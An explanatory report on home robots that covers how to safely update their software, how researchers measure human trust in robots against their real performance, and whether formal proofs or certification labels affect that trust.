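How much of the earlier test evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. The drinks record still applies if only a colour in the app is new. After a change to the Care-O-bot's rules, an engineer could rerun all seven model checks in about a minute. Retraining a learned controller is much riskier because it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. In tests by Chang and colleagues, extra training on harmless demonstrations made π0.5 more dangerous. If the planner runs on a server, the maker can also change the robot's behaviour without installing anything in the home, so the test record has to identify the server's version too.

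Regression tests repeat earlier tests after a change, including one for every fault that engineers have already fixed. They should also cover security, because an update can undo a security measure. According to TechSpot, if a Yarbo owner changed the shared password, a later firmware update restored the old one. But like any limited set of trials, regression tests can easily miss a rare fault.

Digital signatures protect the integrity of updates on their way to the robot. The maker attaches a signature that only its secret key can produce, and the robot refuses software whose signature doesn't match. Neupane and colleagues describe a Jeep that lacked this check and was hacked remotely in 2015 while someone was driving it. The car accepted altered software that could send commands to the steering and brakes, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A signature proves that an update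 came from the maker, but the update can still contain a serious mistake.

In a staged release, a few homes get the update first. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots that each do ten jobs a day, and an update causes a dangerous failure once in 10,000 jobs. If every robot gets the update at once, it will cause about ten such failures a day. If only 100 robots get it, they do 7,000 jobs in the first week, with about a 50% chance of at least one failure. The maker may then catch the fault after one accident instead of dozens, but a first week without failures doesn't show that the update is safe. The first homes should include some with stairs, pets and frail residents, or the early results will make the update look safer than it is.

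If an update goes wrong, rollback restores the previous version. The robot must keep a working copy of the old software and be able to start it without the network, in case the update has broken the connection. Rollback can also bring back an old security hole, so the maker should block rollback to versions with known serious flaws.

Testing a security fix leaves a known vulnerability open for longer, but rushing the fix may introduce a new physical fault. Makers can reduce this conflict by releasing security fixes separately from new skills. According to Tom's Hardware, for example, the Shark flaw could be corrected on the maker's servers without new firmware. Such a fix doesn't change the software that moves the robot, so it can reach every home quickly after a short regression test, while a retrained controller goes through the slower staged release.

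## How is people's trust in a home robot measured, and does it match the robot's performance?

Researchers measure people's trust in a robot with questionnaires, records of what people do, and signals from the brain and body. These measures often give conflicting results. In short experiments, people usually rate a robot lower after it makes mistakes, but they don't always stop following its instructions. To find out whether trust matches performance, researchers have to measure both. A software update can change a robot's abilities overnight, but the household will go on trusting it as before until somebody notices.

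### Asking people

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best-known trust questionnaires, which covers automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is reliable". People rate each one from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers reverse the scores of the negative statements before averaging, so a 2 for "wary" counts as a 6.

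An average trust score can hide differences between kinds of trust. A resident may trust the robot not to bump into her, but doubt that it will remind her to take her tablets and suspect that it passes information to her doctor. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, distinguishes trust in a robot's physical safety, in its reliability, and in the intentions of the robot or the people behind it. People may also interpret the statement containing "deceptive" in different ways, because the word is rarely used of a vacuum cleaner.

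The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by Ullman and Malle, scores performance trust and moral trust separately. People rate from 0 to 7 how well words describe the robot, such as "reliable" and "competent" for performance trust, and "ethical" and "sincere" for moral trust. They can also answer "does not fit", which is fair to people who think a machine can't be sincere, but means that the moral score comes only from those who think it can.

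In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) used the MDMT to measure people's trust in a small humanoid robot, their teammate in a guessing game with a chocolate at stake. In one round the robot turned mean or suddenly played against its partner. Moral trust fell significantly compared with the first round, while the change in performance trust was not significant (*p* = 0.07). An overall average would not show which kind of trust the robot had damaged, so the separate scores are useful. But technical problems had reduced the sample from 24 people to 14, so performance trust may well have fallen too without the test detecting it.

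First impressions can also inflate trust ratings. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, people's trust rose after they met Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, whether or not it explained its behaviour by talking to itself aloud. The researchers suggest that novelty may have hidden any difference between the groups, and that the task involved no risk.

The biggest problem in judging whether people's trust matches a robot's performance is that no trust rating corresponds to a particular success rate. If a robot's reminders are right 90% of the time, nobody can say whether a trust rating of 5.5 out of 7 is too high. Researchers could instead ask people, "Of the next 100 reminders, how many will be right?" and compare the answer with the robot's record.

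### Watching what people do

Behavioural measures of trust include how often people follow a robot's advice, step in to correct it, or check its work. They avoid the vague wording of questionnaires, but every action has possible explanations other than trust. Someone may take a tablet when the robot advises it because she was going to anyway, or skip a check because she is busy. A partial solution is to record a person's decision before and after the robot gives its opinion, and count only the changes.

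To measure calibration, researchers also need to know which advice was correct. Suppose a robot gives a resident 100 medicine reminders. Ninety are correct, and 10 are for a dose the resident has already taken. The table shows four ways the resident might respond.

| Resident's habit | Good advice followed | Good advice refused | Bad advice followed | Bad advice refused | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
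| Always follows the robot | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Follows nine reminders in ten, at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| Checks the pill organiser if a reminder seems odd | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 96 |
| Never follows the robot | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Following bad advice is a sign of overtrust, and refusing good advice is a sign of undertrust. The second and third residents both follow 90 reminders out of 100, which equals the robot's accuracy, so both look perfectly calibrated by compliance rate alone. But the second resident ignores good and bad reminders at the same rate and makes more mistakes than someone who always obeys. The third resident's trust has much better resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

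The harm each mistake does also matters. If a double dose does 20 times as much harm as a missed one, always following the robot results in 200 units of harm (10 × 20). Never following it results in 90, even if the resident forgets every dose without it. Checking when a reminder seems odd results in 42. A robot that is right 90% of the time can therefore be worth listening to but still too unreliable to obey without checking.

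### Odd requests in the Robot House

The best-known experiment on trust in a home robot tested only how people responded to questionable advice. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people aged 19 to 60 to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. In the scenario, each participant was visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out, so the friend's robot received them.

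For some participants, the robot carried out their choices correctly and moved smoothly. For the others, it got a choice wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then made four unusual requests of everyone:

- Throw away a pile of unopened letters.
- Pour orange juice into a plant.
- Pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe.
- Log in to the friend's account with a password that the robot supplied.

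Participants who met a faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and trustworthy than those who met a working one did. But the groups did not clearly differ in how often they did what the robot asked. Overall, 89.4% followed its instructions, according to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*.

The juice was the exception. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 27 of the 40 participants poured it. If the 89.4% covers all 160 requests, people complied with 143 of them, including 116 of the 120 that did not involve juice. This fits another of the 2015 findings, that it mattered whether participants could undo the action, since a guest can take letters back out of a bin but can't get juice out of a plant pot.

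Salem and colleagues analysed participants' explanations and classed 26 people (65%) as having been on "autopilot", meaning they simply followed instructions. Eight (20%) mentioned that they were in an experiment or said that they wouldn't normally act this way, and six (15%) expressed regret. The researchers hadn't asked directly whether the experiment influenced people, so the 20% may be too low.

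Some participants also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. Their compliance may show trust in the university, since they could reasonably expect it not to let them ruin a stranger's belongings. Trust in Lee and See's sense requires vulnerability, and they had little to lose themselves, so compliance here is a poor measure of it.

It is also unclear what a guest with well-calibrated trust should have done. A robot that navigates badly may still be right that its owner wants the letters thrown away. The requests were odd in both groups, and the navigation errors were only indirect evidence about whether to follow them. A better test would also include sensible requests, to see whether people distinguish them from the odd ones.

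### What 40 people can show

The study was too small to establish that a robot's faults make no difference to compliance. Suppose each group had 20 people, and the 27 who poured the juice were 16 with the correct robot and 11 with the faulty one. That would be a large drop in compliance, from 80% to 55%. But Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives *p* = 0.18, so the study would still have reported no significant difference.

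If faults really reduced the share of people who poured the juice from 80% to 55%, a study with 20 people per group would have less than a 40% chance of detecting it. The study would need about 54 per group for an 80% chance. The other three requests add little evidence because nearly everyone complied with them, which left little room for a difference.

The high overall rate of compliance is more secure. Even if all 17 refusals came from the group with the faulty robot, those 20 people still complied with 63 of the 80 requests they received, or 79%. So the study is good evidence that people will do strange things for a robot they have just seen fail, at least in a university test house.

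Salem and colleagues worry about what this could mean for care at home. If a malfunctioning robot repeated a medicine reminder, a person with dementia might take the dose each time.

### People don't obey robots everywhere

The result was even more extreme in an evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues, in which a robot guided participants to a meeting room, in some cases badly, before artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. Everyone then followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in (also reported in Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*). Washburn and colleagues note that only about a third of participants had noticed the other door. Some may have followed the robot because they didn't know there was another way out.

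Compliance was much lower when a robot asked strangers to let it into student housing at Harvard. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, people on their own admitted it in 19% of trials and groups in 71%. The requests were too different from those in the Robot House for a close comparison, but the results show that compliance is not always high. Responses to the same request can also vary greatly depending on who else is present, which matters in a home with several residents.

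Washburn and colleagues had a delivery robot lead students through a library to an emergency exit fitted with an alarm. They found no overtrust, as nobody opened the door. However, the robot communicated only with simple sounds, and many participants didn't understand what they were meant to do, so their inaction may have had little to do with distrust. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought it was malfunctioning.

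### Good manners and hazard warnings

Undertrust can be dangerous too, for example if someone ignores a correct warning that the oven is on. In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian studied this with 30 people solving sudoku puzzles in the Robot House. A robot interrupted them four times to warn them, first about the oven, then twice about power sockets that were on in the kitchen, and finally about a Pepper robot that was supposedly overheating in another room.

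For one group, the robot approached from the front, kept a comfortable distance and said "Excuse me?" For the other, it interrupted from behind, passed too close and said "Hey!" The hazard warnings themselves were the same. In Menon, in *An Experiment Demonstrating the Link between Social Credibility and Safety*, the response rates for three of the warnings are:

| Warning | Polite robot | Rude robot |
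| --- | --- | --- |
| Oven left on | 79% | 50% |
| Power sockets, second warning | 71% | 31% |
| Overheating Pepper | 79% | 56% |

These differences are large, but the evidence for them is weak. The percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 people, although both accounts report two groups of 15. The largest difference would then be 10 of 14 people against 5 of 16, which gives *p* = 0.07 even before allowing for its being the largest of several comparisons. Holthaus and colleagues describe only a trend. The University of York's *Assuring safety and social credibility* overstates the result when it says that the team "demonstrated" the link.

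If the effect is real, a robot's manners can lead people to trust it more or less than its performance warrants. The rude robot was right about the oven, so people who ignored it trusted it too little. But some people who responded to it went to look and left the appliance alone, and those who switched something off inspected the surroundings more thoroughly first. That caution would be useful with a robot that often gave false alarms, and a politer robot might discourage it.

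The experiment also changed distance, position, gaze and wording at once, so a designer who wants people to act on oven warnings can't tell from it whether to change what the robot says or the route it takes.

### How overtrust builds up

People in the Robot House had only just met the robot. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach simulated a longer relationship between people and a robot. Their 110 participants, mainly students or people with an academic background, imagined going on a 28-day safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, with videos and interesting facts, and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help if necessary.

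The robot fed the cat every day for three weeks and then failed to feed it for three days in a row. If a participant went on the jungle trip on all three days, the cat died. The researchers measured trust on a scale from 0 to 10 and counted the checks.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (with failures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
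| Average checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the imaginary cats, 58.2% died. Before the trip, participants had also watched a video of the robot either succeeding or failing to prepare food. Initial trust was much higher among those who saw it succeed (6.5 against 3.5), but after a week of successful feeding the gap had shrunk (7.6 against 6.8). Neither the video nor customer reviews significantly affected how many cats died.

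Twenty-one successful days in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13% a day, by the same calculation that applies to any perfect test record. That weakens the objection, which Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge, that anyone would trust a machine with such a good record. The cat could survive 2.5 days without food, so checking every second day would have been enough to save it, but by the third week people were checking on only about one day in three. Checking was a small burden compared with losing the cat, so that does seem like too much trust.

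The averages probably hide big differences between people. If everyone had checked at random on a third of the days, at most about 44% of the cats would have died, even if a check on the third day of the failure came too late to save them. The actual death rate was higher, which suggests that a cautious minority made most of the checks. A study of real homes should therefore report how many households never check, as well as the average.

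People might take better care of a real cat than an imaginary one. The four weeks were also simulated, so the study can't show how quickly trust grows when successful feedings are a day apart.

Ullrich and colleagues discuss programming harmless failures at regular intervals so that people don't get used to perfect performance. Their example is a coffee machine that pours too much water about every third time. They consider the idea questionable, and it would be worse for a robot that reminds people to take medicine. A false reminder isn't harmless, and people who knew that the maker staged some mistakes might ignore a real mistake.

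### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2026) combined questionnaires with measures of behaviour, brain activity and the hormone oxytocin. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure.

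Half of the men met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, and the rest met one that stayed still. In each round, the participant chose an item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the participant could then change his mind. The first two rounds went well, but in the third Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

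Trust ratings fell for both versions of the robot. Its influence score, which reflects how often people changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Ratings and behaviour changed together here, unlike in the Robot House. One likely reason is that Pepper's errors affected the advice itself. People can more easily reject a nonsensical argument than infer from a robot's bad driving that it is wrong about the letters.

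Accounts of the study differ on whether the robot's expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Four of the researchers write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains handled the errors. The second description seems safer, because the evidence that expressiveness worsened the loss comes mainly from exploratory analyses linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and behaviour.

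When the expressive robot made errors, activity increased in brain areas used to monitor uncertainty and work out what others intend. Higher oxytocin was also associated with lower trust. The researchers did not find this pattern of brain activity with the motionless robot. They suggest that people treated the expressive robot's mistakes as bad behaviour by a social partner and the motionless robot's as technical glitches.

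The errors always came in the third round of the main experiment, so boredom or tiredness could account for some of the drop in influence. Topoglu and colleagues report small, consistent support from further analyses in which the order varied. The participants were all young men and the errors were in conversation, so the results may not apply to women, older people, or physical errors such as dropping a plate.

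Pepper also had a hidden operator, as did the robots in Jelínek and Fischer's game and the university library. Heron and Lau (2026) ran a small pilot with a fully autonomous robot, and note in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers rarely study how trust forms with such robots. An operator can have a robot make the same mistake at the same point for every participant, whereas an autonomous robot's mistakes are harder to anticipate and may be harder for people to understand.

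### What brain signals and hormones can add

Physiological measures can detect responses that people don't report in a questionnaire, and they don't require interrupting the task. But they are hard to interpret. For example, more activity at the front of the brain could mean distrust, surprise or the effort of following an illogical argument.

Oxytocin is even more ambiguous. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, the hormone fell when people interacted with PARO, a seal-shaped robot, and those with lower levels were more willing to meet it again. *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships* links higher levels to closer relationships with companion robots. Stress can also raise oxytocin, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether someone with a high reading is fond of the robot or afraid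 of it.

Liking is also a poor measure of trust, because a household might reasonably enjoy a clumsy robot's company and still not trust it to carry soup. Neuroscience News' *Why Humans Find Faulty Robots More Likable* reports an experiment in which people liked a faulty robot significantly more than a flawless one. Hamacher and colleagues likewise found in 2016 that people favoured an expressive, communicative robot over a more efficient one.

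### Repairing trust

Jelínek and Fischer also tested whether a robot could regain trust after acting against its partner in a game. The robot admitted its faults, expressed remorse and then behaved well for the rest of the game. Trust was significantly higher afterwards than just after the violation (*p* = 0.01). Because the apology and the good behaviour came together, we can't tell which worked, or whether people would have forgiven the robot anyway once the bad behaviour stopped. Ayaz and colleagues also want to test whether acknowledging an error, apologising or signalling good intent can repair trust.

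A resident's trust in a robot should recover when the robot's performance does, so an apology that restores trust sooner is not always an improvement. Suppose a robot misses the five o'clock reminder whenever the doorbell rings at the wrong moment. If it apologises and the resident trusts it as much as before, she is no safer, because the fault remains. It would be more useful for the robot to explain that the doorbell interrupted the reminder, that this could happen again, and that she should use her pill organiser until the maker fixes the problem.

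### Trust over months at home

Good evidence about trust over months in real homes still seems to be lacking. Salem and colleagues call for long-term experiments and ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. The week-long dementia study and the four-day family study recorded how people lived with a robot but were too short to answer that question. Research on people who have lived with companion robots for longer has looked at emotional bonds rather than whether someone should rely on a robot's reminders.

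A good robot seldom gives bad advice, so researchers have few chances to see how people respond to it. If a robot gives one pill reminder a day and 1% are wrong, each household will get only three or four wrong reminders a year. To observe about 90 responses to wrong reminders, researchers would need 100 homes for three months. For each reminder, they could record whether it was right, whether the person checked the pill organiser first, and whether the person followed the reminder. Once a month, they could also ask each person how many of the next 100 reminders they expect to be right.

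Researchers can't deliberately give people false medicine reminders to speed this up. They could have the robot make safer mistakes, such as telling someone that a closed fridge is open, although people may be less careful about a fridge than about their medicine.

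## Does proof or certification make people trust a robot?

A good home robot fails so rarely that a household learns little about its failure rate by living with it. A proof or an independent certificate could supply the missing evidence if people took notice of it. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this with a robot. In the closest experiment so far, which used an AI investment adviser, formal verification made no measurable difference to trust. Certification labels have raised trust in some studies but not in others.

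### From a proof to a person's decision

The early Care-O-bot studies came with a hope that proofs would help convince users as well as engineers, since Dixon and colleagues counted people's perceptions of a robot as part of its trustworthiness. For a proof to influence a resident, four things have to happen:

1. She hears that the proof exists.
2. She understands what it covers.
3. She believes it.
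4. She acts on it, for example by no longer checking the fridge door herself.

If 70% of people got through each step, only 24% would get through all four (0.7⁴).

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe a similar process in their trustworthiness assessment model. It starts from the idea that nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly. People infer it from cues, such as past performance, a company logo or a certificate. The accuracy of their judgment depends on four conditions:

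- Relevance: the cue really does indicate trustworthiness. A proof about medicine reminders is irrelevant to whether the robot spills tea.
- Availability: the person can get at the cue. A proof in an engineering journal is out of reach for most residents.
- Detection: the person notices the cue, which is unlikely if it sits behind a link in an app.
- Utilisation: the person interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight.

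In this model, trustworthiness also depends on what each person needs. For example, a proof that the robot will say aloud that the fridge is open is no use to a deaf resident.

Schlicker and colleagues call a certificate a secondary cue, because it passes on someone else's assessment. This saves people effort, but information can get lost. Suppose engineers prove that the robot always finishes a fridge warning once it has started it. The certifier writes "warning function verified", the shop writes "mathematically proven" on its website, and a daughter tells her mother that the robot never forgets. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, but the daughter's claim leaves out all the conditions of the proof.

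### An experiment with a verified investment adviser

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether a proof influences ordinary users. They recruited people in Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 520 responses. Each participant imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. The rest would go into an account where it would lose value to inflation and fees.

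The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers:

- 129 people got FinBot, an AI adviser, with no information about any checks.
- 130 got FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars.
- 133 got a FinBot that the bank described as mathematically verified.
- 128 got a human adviser with certified training.

According to the text about the verified FinBot, it had "formal guarantees for its correct functioning", but these did not ensure appropriate working processes. According to the text about the certified FinBot, TÜV had checked its processes, but this did not ensure that it worked correctly. After a simulated interview about their finances and preferences, participants saw a proposed portfolio, chose a sum and filled in questionnaires. One questionnaire measured perceived dependability, for instance by asking how predictable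 the adviser seemed, so it recorded participants' impressions, unlike the engineering measures of dependability.

| | No assurance | Certified | Verified | Human adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Perceived dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
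| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust and perceived dependability did not differ significantly among the three versions of FinBot. The only significant difference was in people's sense of understanding, which was clearly higher for the verified version than for the one with no assurance.

Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of verification on trust runs from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.10 on the five-point scale. If the proof raised trust at all, it probably did so only slightly. The trust questionnaire seems to have measured something relevant, since trust scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested.

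The difference in investment was not statistically significant, despite the €15,000 gap between the medians. People favoured round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can move the median a long way. The averages differed by only about €4,300, and a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from €3,000 less to €12,000 more with the verified adviser. The verified FinBot also had the largest share of people who invested nothing (7.5%). Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may influence behaviour without people realising it, which is possible, but chance could easily have produced these differences.

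In the questionnaire, people reported a stronger sense that they knew how the adviser worked, but nobody tested whether they were right. Mentioning a proof could make a system seem clearer without explaining anything about it. If this happened with a home robot, its owners might check it less without knowing any more about when it fails.

### Success and failure mattered far more

Participants then learned how their investment had done over five imaginary years. A random half heard that it had gained 10% a year, which would have turned €50,000 into about €80,500. The rest heard that it had lost 3% a year, which would have left about €42,900.

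Afterwards, people who heard about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, while those who heard about a loss rated it at 3.42. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect. However, the text attributed the results to market conditions as well as to the adviser's ability.

Tausch and colleagues expected a loss to reduce trust more when the adviser was certified or verified, because people would feel that someone had broken a promise. They found no clear evidence of this. The drop in trust varied across the four advisers (*p* = 0.04), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between them. The human adviser started with the most trust and lost the most, though this may not be a real pattern. Changes in mistrust and perceived dependability did not vary with the type of adviser.

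Schlicker and colleagues cite other research in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than large-scale test results did. A resident would probably also judge a robot by personal experience, such as whether this week's reminders came, even though such experience is weak evidence about a rare fault.

### What may not transfer to a home robot

Unlike a home robot, FinBot has no body and can't knock anyone over. The money in the study was also imaginary, and Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with something to lose. A daughter choosing a robot to look after her mother may read about a proof much more carefully than someone earning about €3 for a survey. But people who live with a robot see how it behaves every day, so their own experience could soon outweigh anything they had read.

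The explanation of the proof was also brief, and a longer one might work better. Tausch and colleagues plan a follow-up study with a fuller explanation and a financial incentive.

The scenario may have made the proof less convincing. FinBot was supposedly proven to respect each customer's preferences, but everyone saw the same mix of cautious and risky investments, including cryptocurrencies. Someone who had just asked for low risk had good reason to doubt that the proof meant much. A robot's owner would have similar doubts if the robot's behavior seemed to contradict its certificate.

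Lay people can't judge a proof for themselves, whether it concerns a bank's software or a robot's rules, so this part of the result is probably the most transferable.

### Why studies of certification labels disagree

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues also found in *In seal we trust?* (2024) that seals for AI systems generally made no difference to trust, although trust rose when people trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification the most, although they understood verification seals the least. This suggests that some people want a proof because of what they imagine it covers.

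By contrast, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) found that a certification label raised trust among 302 people in Switzerland. Each person rated their trust in an AI in one high-stakes situation, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes situation, such as route planning. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 in the high-stakes situations and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones.

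The studies' different designs may explain much of the disagreement. Tausch and colleagues showed each person only one adviser, so nobody could compare a verified FinBot with an unverified one. In the Swiss survey, only the label changed between the two ratings, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The survey also had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without a label. But someone comparing two robots in a shop is in much the same position as the Swiss participants. Labels may therefore influence which robot people buy more than how much they trust it at home.

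Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate imaginary products that are closer to a home robot, a smart fridge and a voice assistant. Labels graded data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose with the grade. People trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate grade, so a low grade reduced their trust. Low grades can therefore help people calibrate their trust, which is hard to do with a seal that appears only on good products. However, text labels produced more trust than graphical ones for the same grades, so part of the effect came from presentation rather than the product.

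Any trust gained from a label may also fade with use. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a study in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification initially raised trust and made people less vigilant, but these effects shrank once people had used the system. People with a certified home robot could therefore be least watchful in the first few days, when they know least about its faults.

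The choice of certifier matters too. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found in *Trustworthy enough?* that third-party involvement in development and testing had a crucial influence on how people judged AI medical advisers. But a certificate from TÜV, a well-known certifier, did not raise trust in FinBot.

### What a direct test with a robot could look like

Studies of trust in robots usually focus on the robot's appearance or behaviour. In *A Study of Perceived Safety for Soft Robotics in Caregiving Tasks* (2025), for example, a robot arm with a soft gripper swept a towel along the arms of 106 people aged 18 to 89, who rated their trust in robots before and after.

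Researchers could adapt this set-up to test whether a proof affects trust. They could tell a random half of the participants that engineers had proved a limit on how hard the robot arm would press, and tell the others nothing. Besides asking about trust, they could record how many people agreed to take part and how many pulled their own arm away.

Such a study would need more people. With 53 in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, but the effects in the Swiss label survey ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, and its before-and-after design probably made them larger. Detecting a difference of 0.27 between two separate groups would take more than 200 people in each.

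### Should a proof try to win people's trust?

Salehi Fathabadi argues in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that research on safety proofs and research on trust have developed separately. As a result, engineers produce proofs that hardly anyone else can read, while studies of trust lack the rigour that dangerous machines require. Salehi Fathabadi proposes asking, "How can we prove our system behaves in ways that justify trust?" An action would count as trustworthy for a particular user if it were explainable at that user's level of expertise, predictable in the task and safe in the situation. Engineers would verify these three properties together.

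For the Care-O-bot, one such requirement might be that whenever the robot breaks off a medicine reminder, it immediately explains why:

□(reminder_interrupted ⇒ ○says_why)

A model checker could check this, and the resident would notice the result without ever hearing about the proof.

The main difficulty is that behaviour can produce trust without justifying it. Salehi Fathabadi suggests formalising behaviours that experiments have linked to trust. A robot could meet such requirements by approaching politely and explaining itself clearly, yet still give wrong warnings. The paper's claim that safety proofs consistently fail to produce trust also needs better evidence. It cites a survey in which only 44% of people worldwide felt comfortable with businesses using AI, but this question was about AI in general, not systems with proofs.

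Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an intelligent system that raises or lowers a user's trust. This includes a robot's admission that it isn't sure which tablets to fetch. A proof counts only if the resident hears about it. Israelsen's example is an unmanned vehicle that tells its operator how likely its plan is to succeed, or that the mission is not going as expected.

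Unlike a seal, this kind of information can change from hour to hour. The definition's weakness is that it also includes cues unrelated to performance, such as a humanlike face. Israelsen's stated aim is an appropriate level of trust, but an assurance may not achieve it.

### When people read too much into a seal

Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, warns of "certification theatre", in which a system meets formal requirements without addressing people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability.

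The Swiss label study shows how this could happen. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Interviewees pointed out that it gave no information on how often an AI's answers were right, and some feared it could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 interviewees thought the "fair user interaction" criterion matched their expectations. Yet in the survey the label raised trust even in AI for medical diagnosis, where accuracy is vital.

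Tausch and colleagues describe a similar problem with an early seal for online shops. The seal covered business and security practices, but it led customers to expect better products.

Researchers can also promise too much. Tausch and colleagues write that an AI verified for every possible input "is guaranteed to work correctly in all situations during its real-world operation". The property in their example is much narrower: a cautious customer always gets a low-risk portfolio, and only customers who accept risk may get a risky one. An adviser with this property could still lose money every year. The two Care-O-bot models, which produced opposite results about trips to the kitchen, are another reason to state a proof's assumptions.

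### The case for judging proofs by other standards

There are good reasons not to judge a proof by whether it raises users' trust. If a proof attempt reveals a fault and the maker fixes it, the robot is safer even if the resident never hears about it. Proofs also give regulators evidence that experts can examine, even if few residents read it, just as few people read the safety calculations for the lifts they use.

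More trust isn't always desirable either. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a uniform increase, because people should have some distrust of an untrustworthy system. A seal that raised trust in every robot equally would harm the owners of untrustworthy ones.

Based on their results, Tausch and colleagues recommend paying for formal verification only when its benefit is very clear and the provider presents the process and results in a way that users can understand. They also suggest that professional buyers may respond to it more than consumers do. This is sensible advice for a company that wants a proof for its advertising, but it doesn't justify skipping a proof that could expose a dangerous fault.

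Makers should still explain their proofs to users, who otherwise can't tell when to check the robot's work. It is better to judge an explanation by whether users rely on the robot where the proof applies and check its work elsewhere than by how much it raises their trust.

### A plain statement of one proof

Salehi Fathabadi recommends telling people what a proof has established, under which assumptions and with what confidence. For the Care-O-bot's fridge warning, which Dixon and colleagues proved would always finish once the robot had scheduled it, a statement for residents might read:

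> Once the robot has started on a fridge warning, it will go to the living room and say that the fridge door is open, without breaking off to do something else. Engineers used a computer to check every order of events in a simplified model of the robot's rules, assuming that the robot can reach the living room, that its battery and loudspeaker work, and that nobody switches it off. The check does not show that the robot will notice every open door, or how soon it will come. It may answer the doorbell first, and if the bell never stops ringing, the warning may never come. Someone may also have shut the fridge by the time the robot speaks. It is still worth checking the fridge yourself. If the robot's rules change, this statement no longer applies until the engineers repeat the check.

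Many people won't read all of this, so the robot's screen could show just the first paragraph and the advice to keep checking the fridge. Relatives and care staff could get the full text.

The full version should include the assumptions because a family can spot problems that engineers can't. They may know that the doorbell sticks, or that the resident spends her afternoons in the bedroom and wouldn't hear a warning in the living room. Salehi Fathabadi proposes "participatory verification", which would let people challenge such assumptions during the checking process. The proposal is illustrated with a case about self-driving vehicles and has not yet been tested in an experiment.

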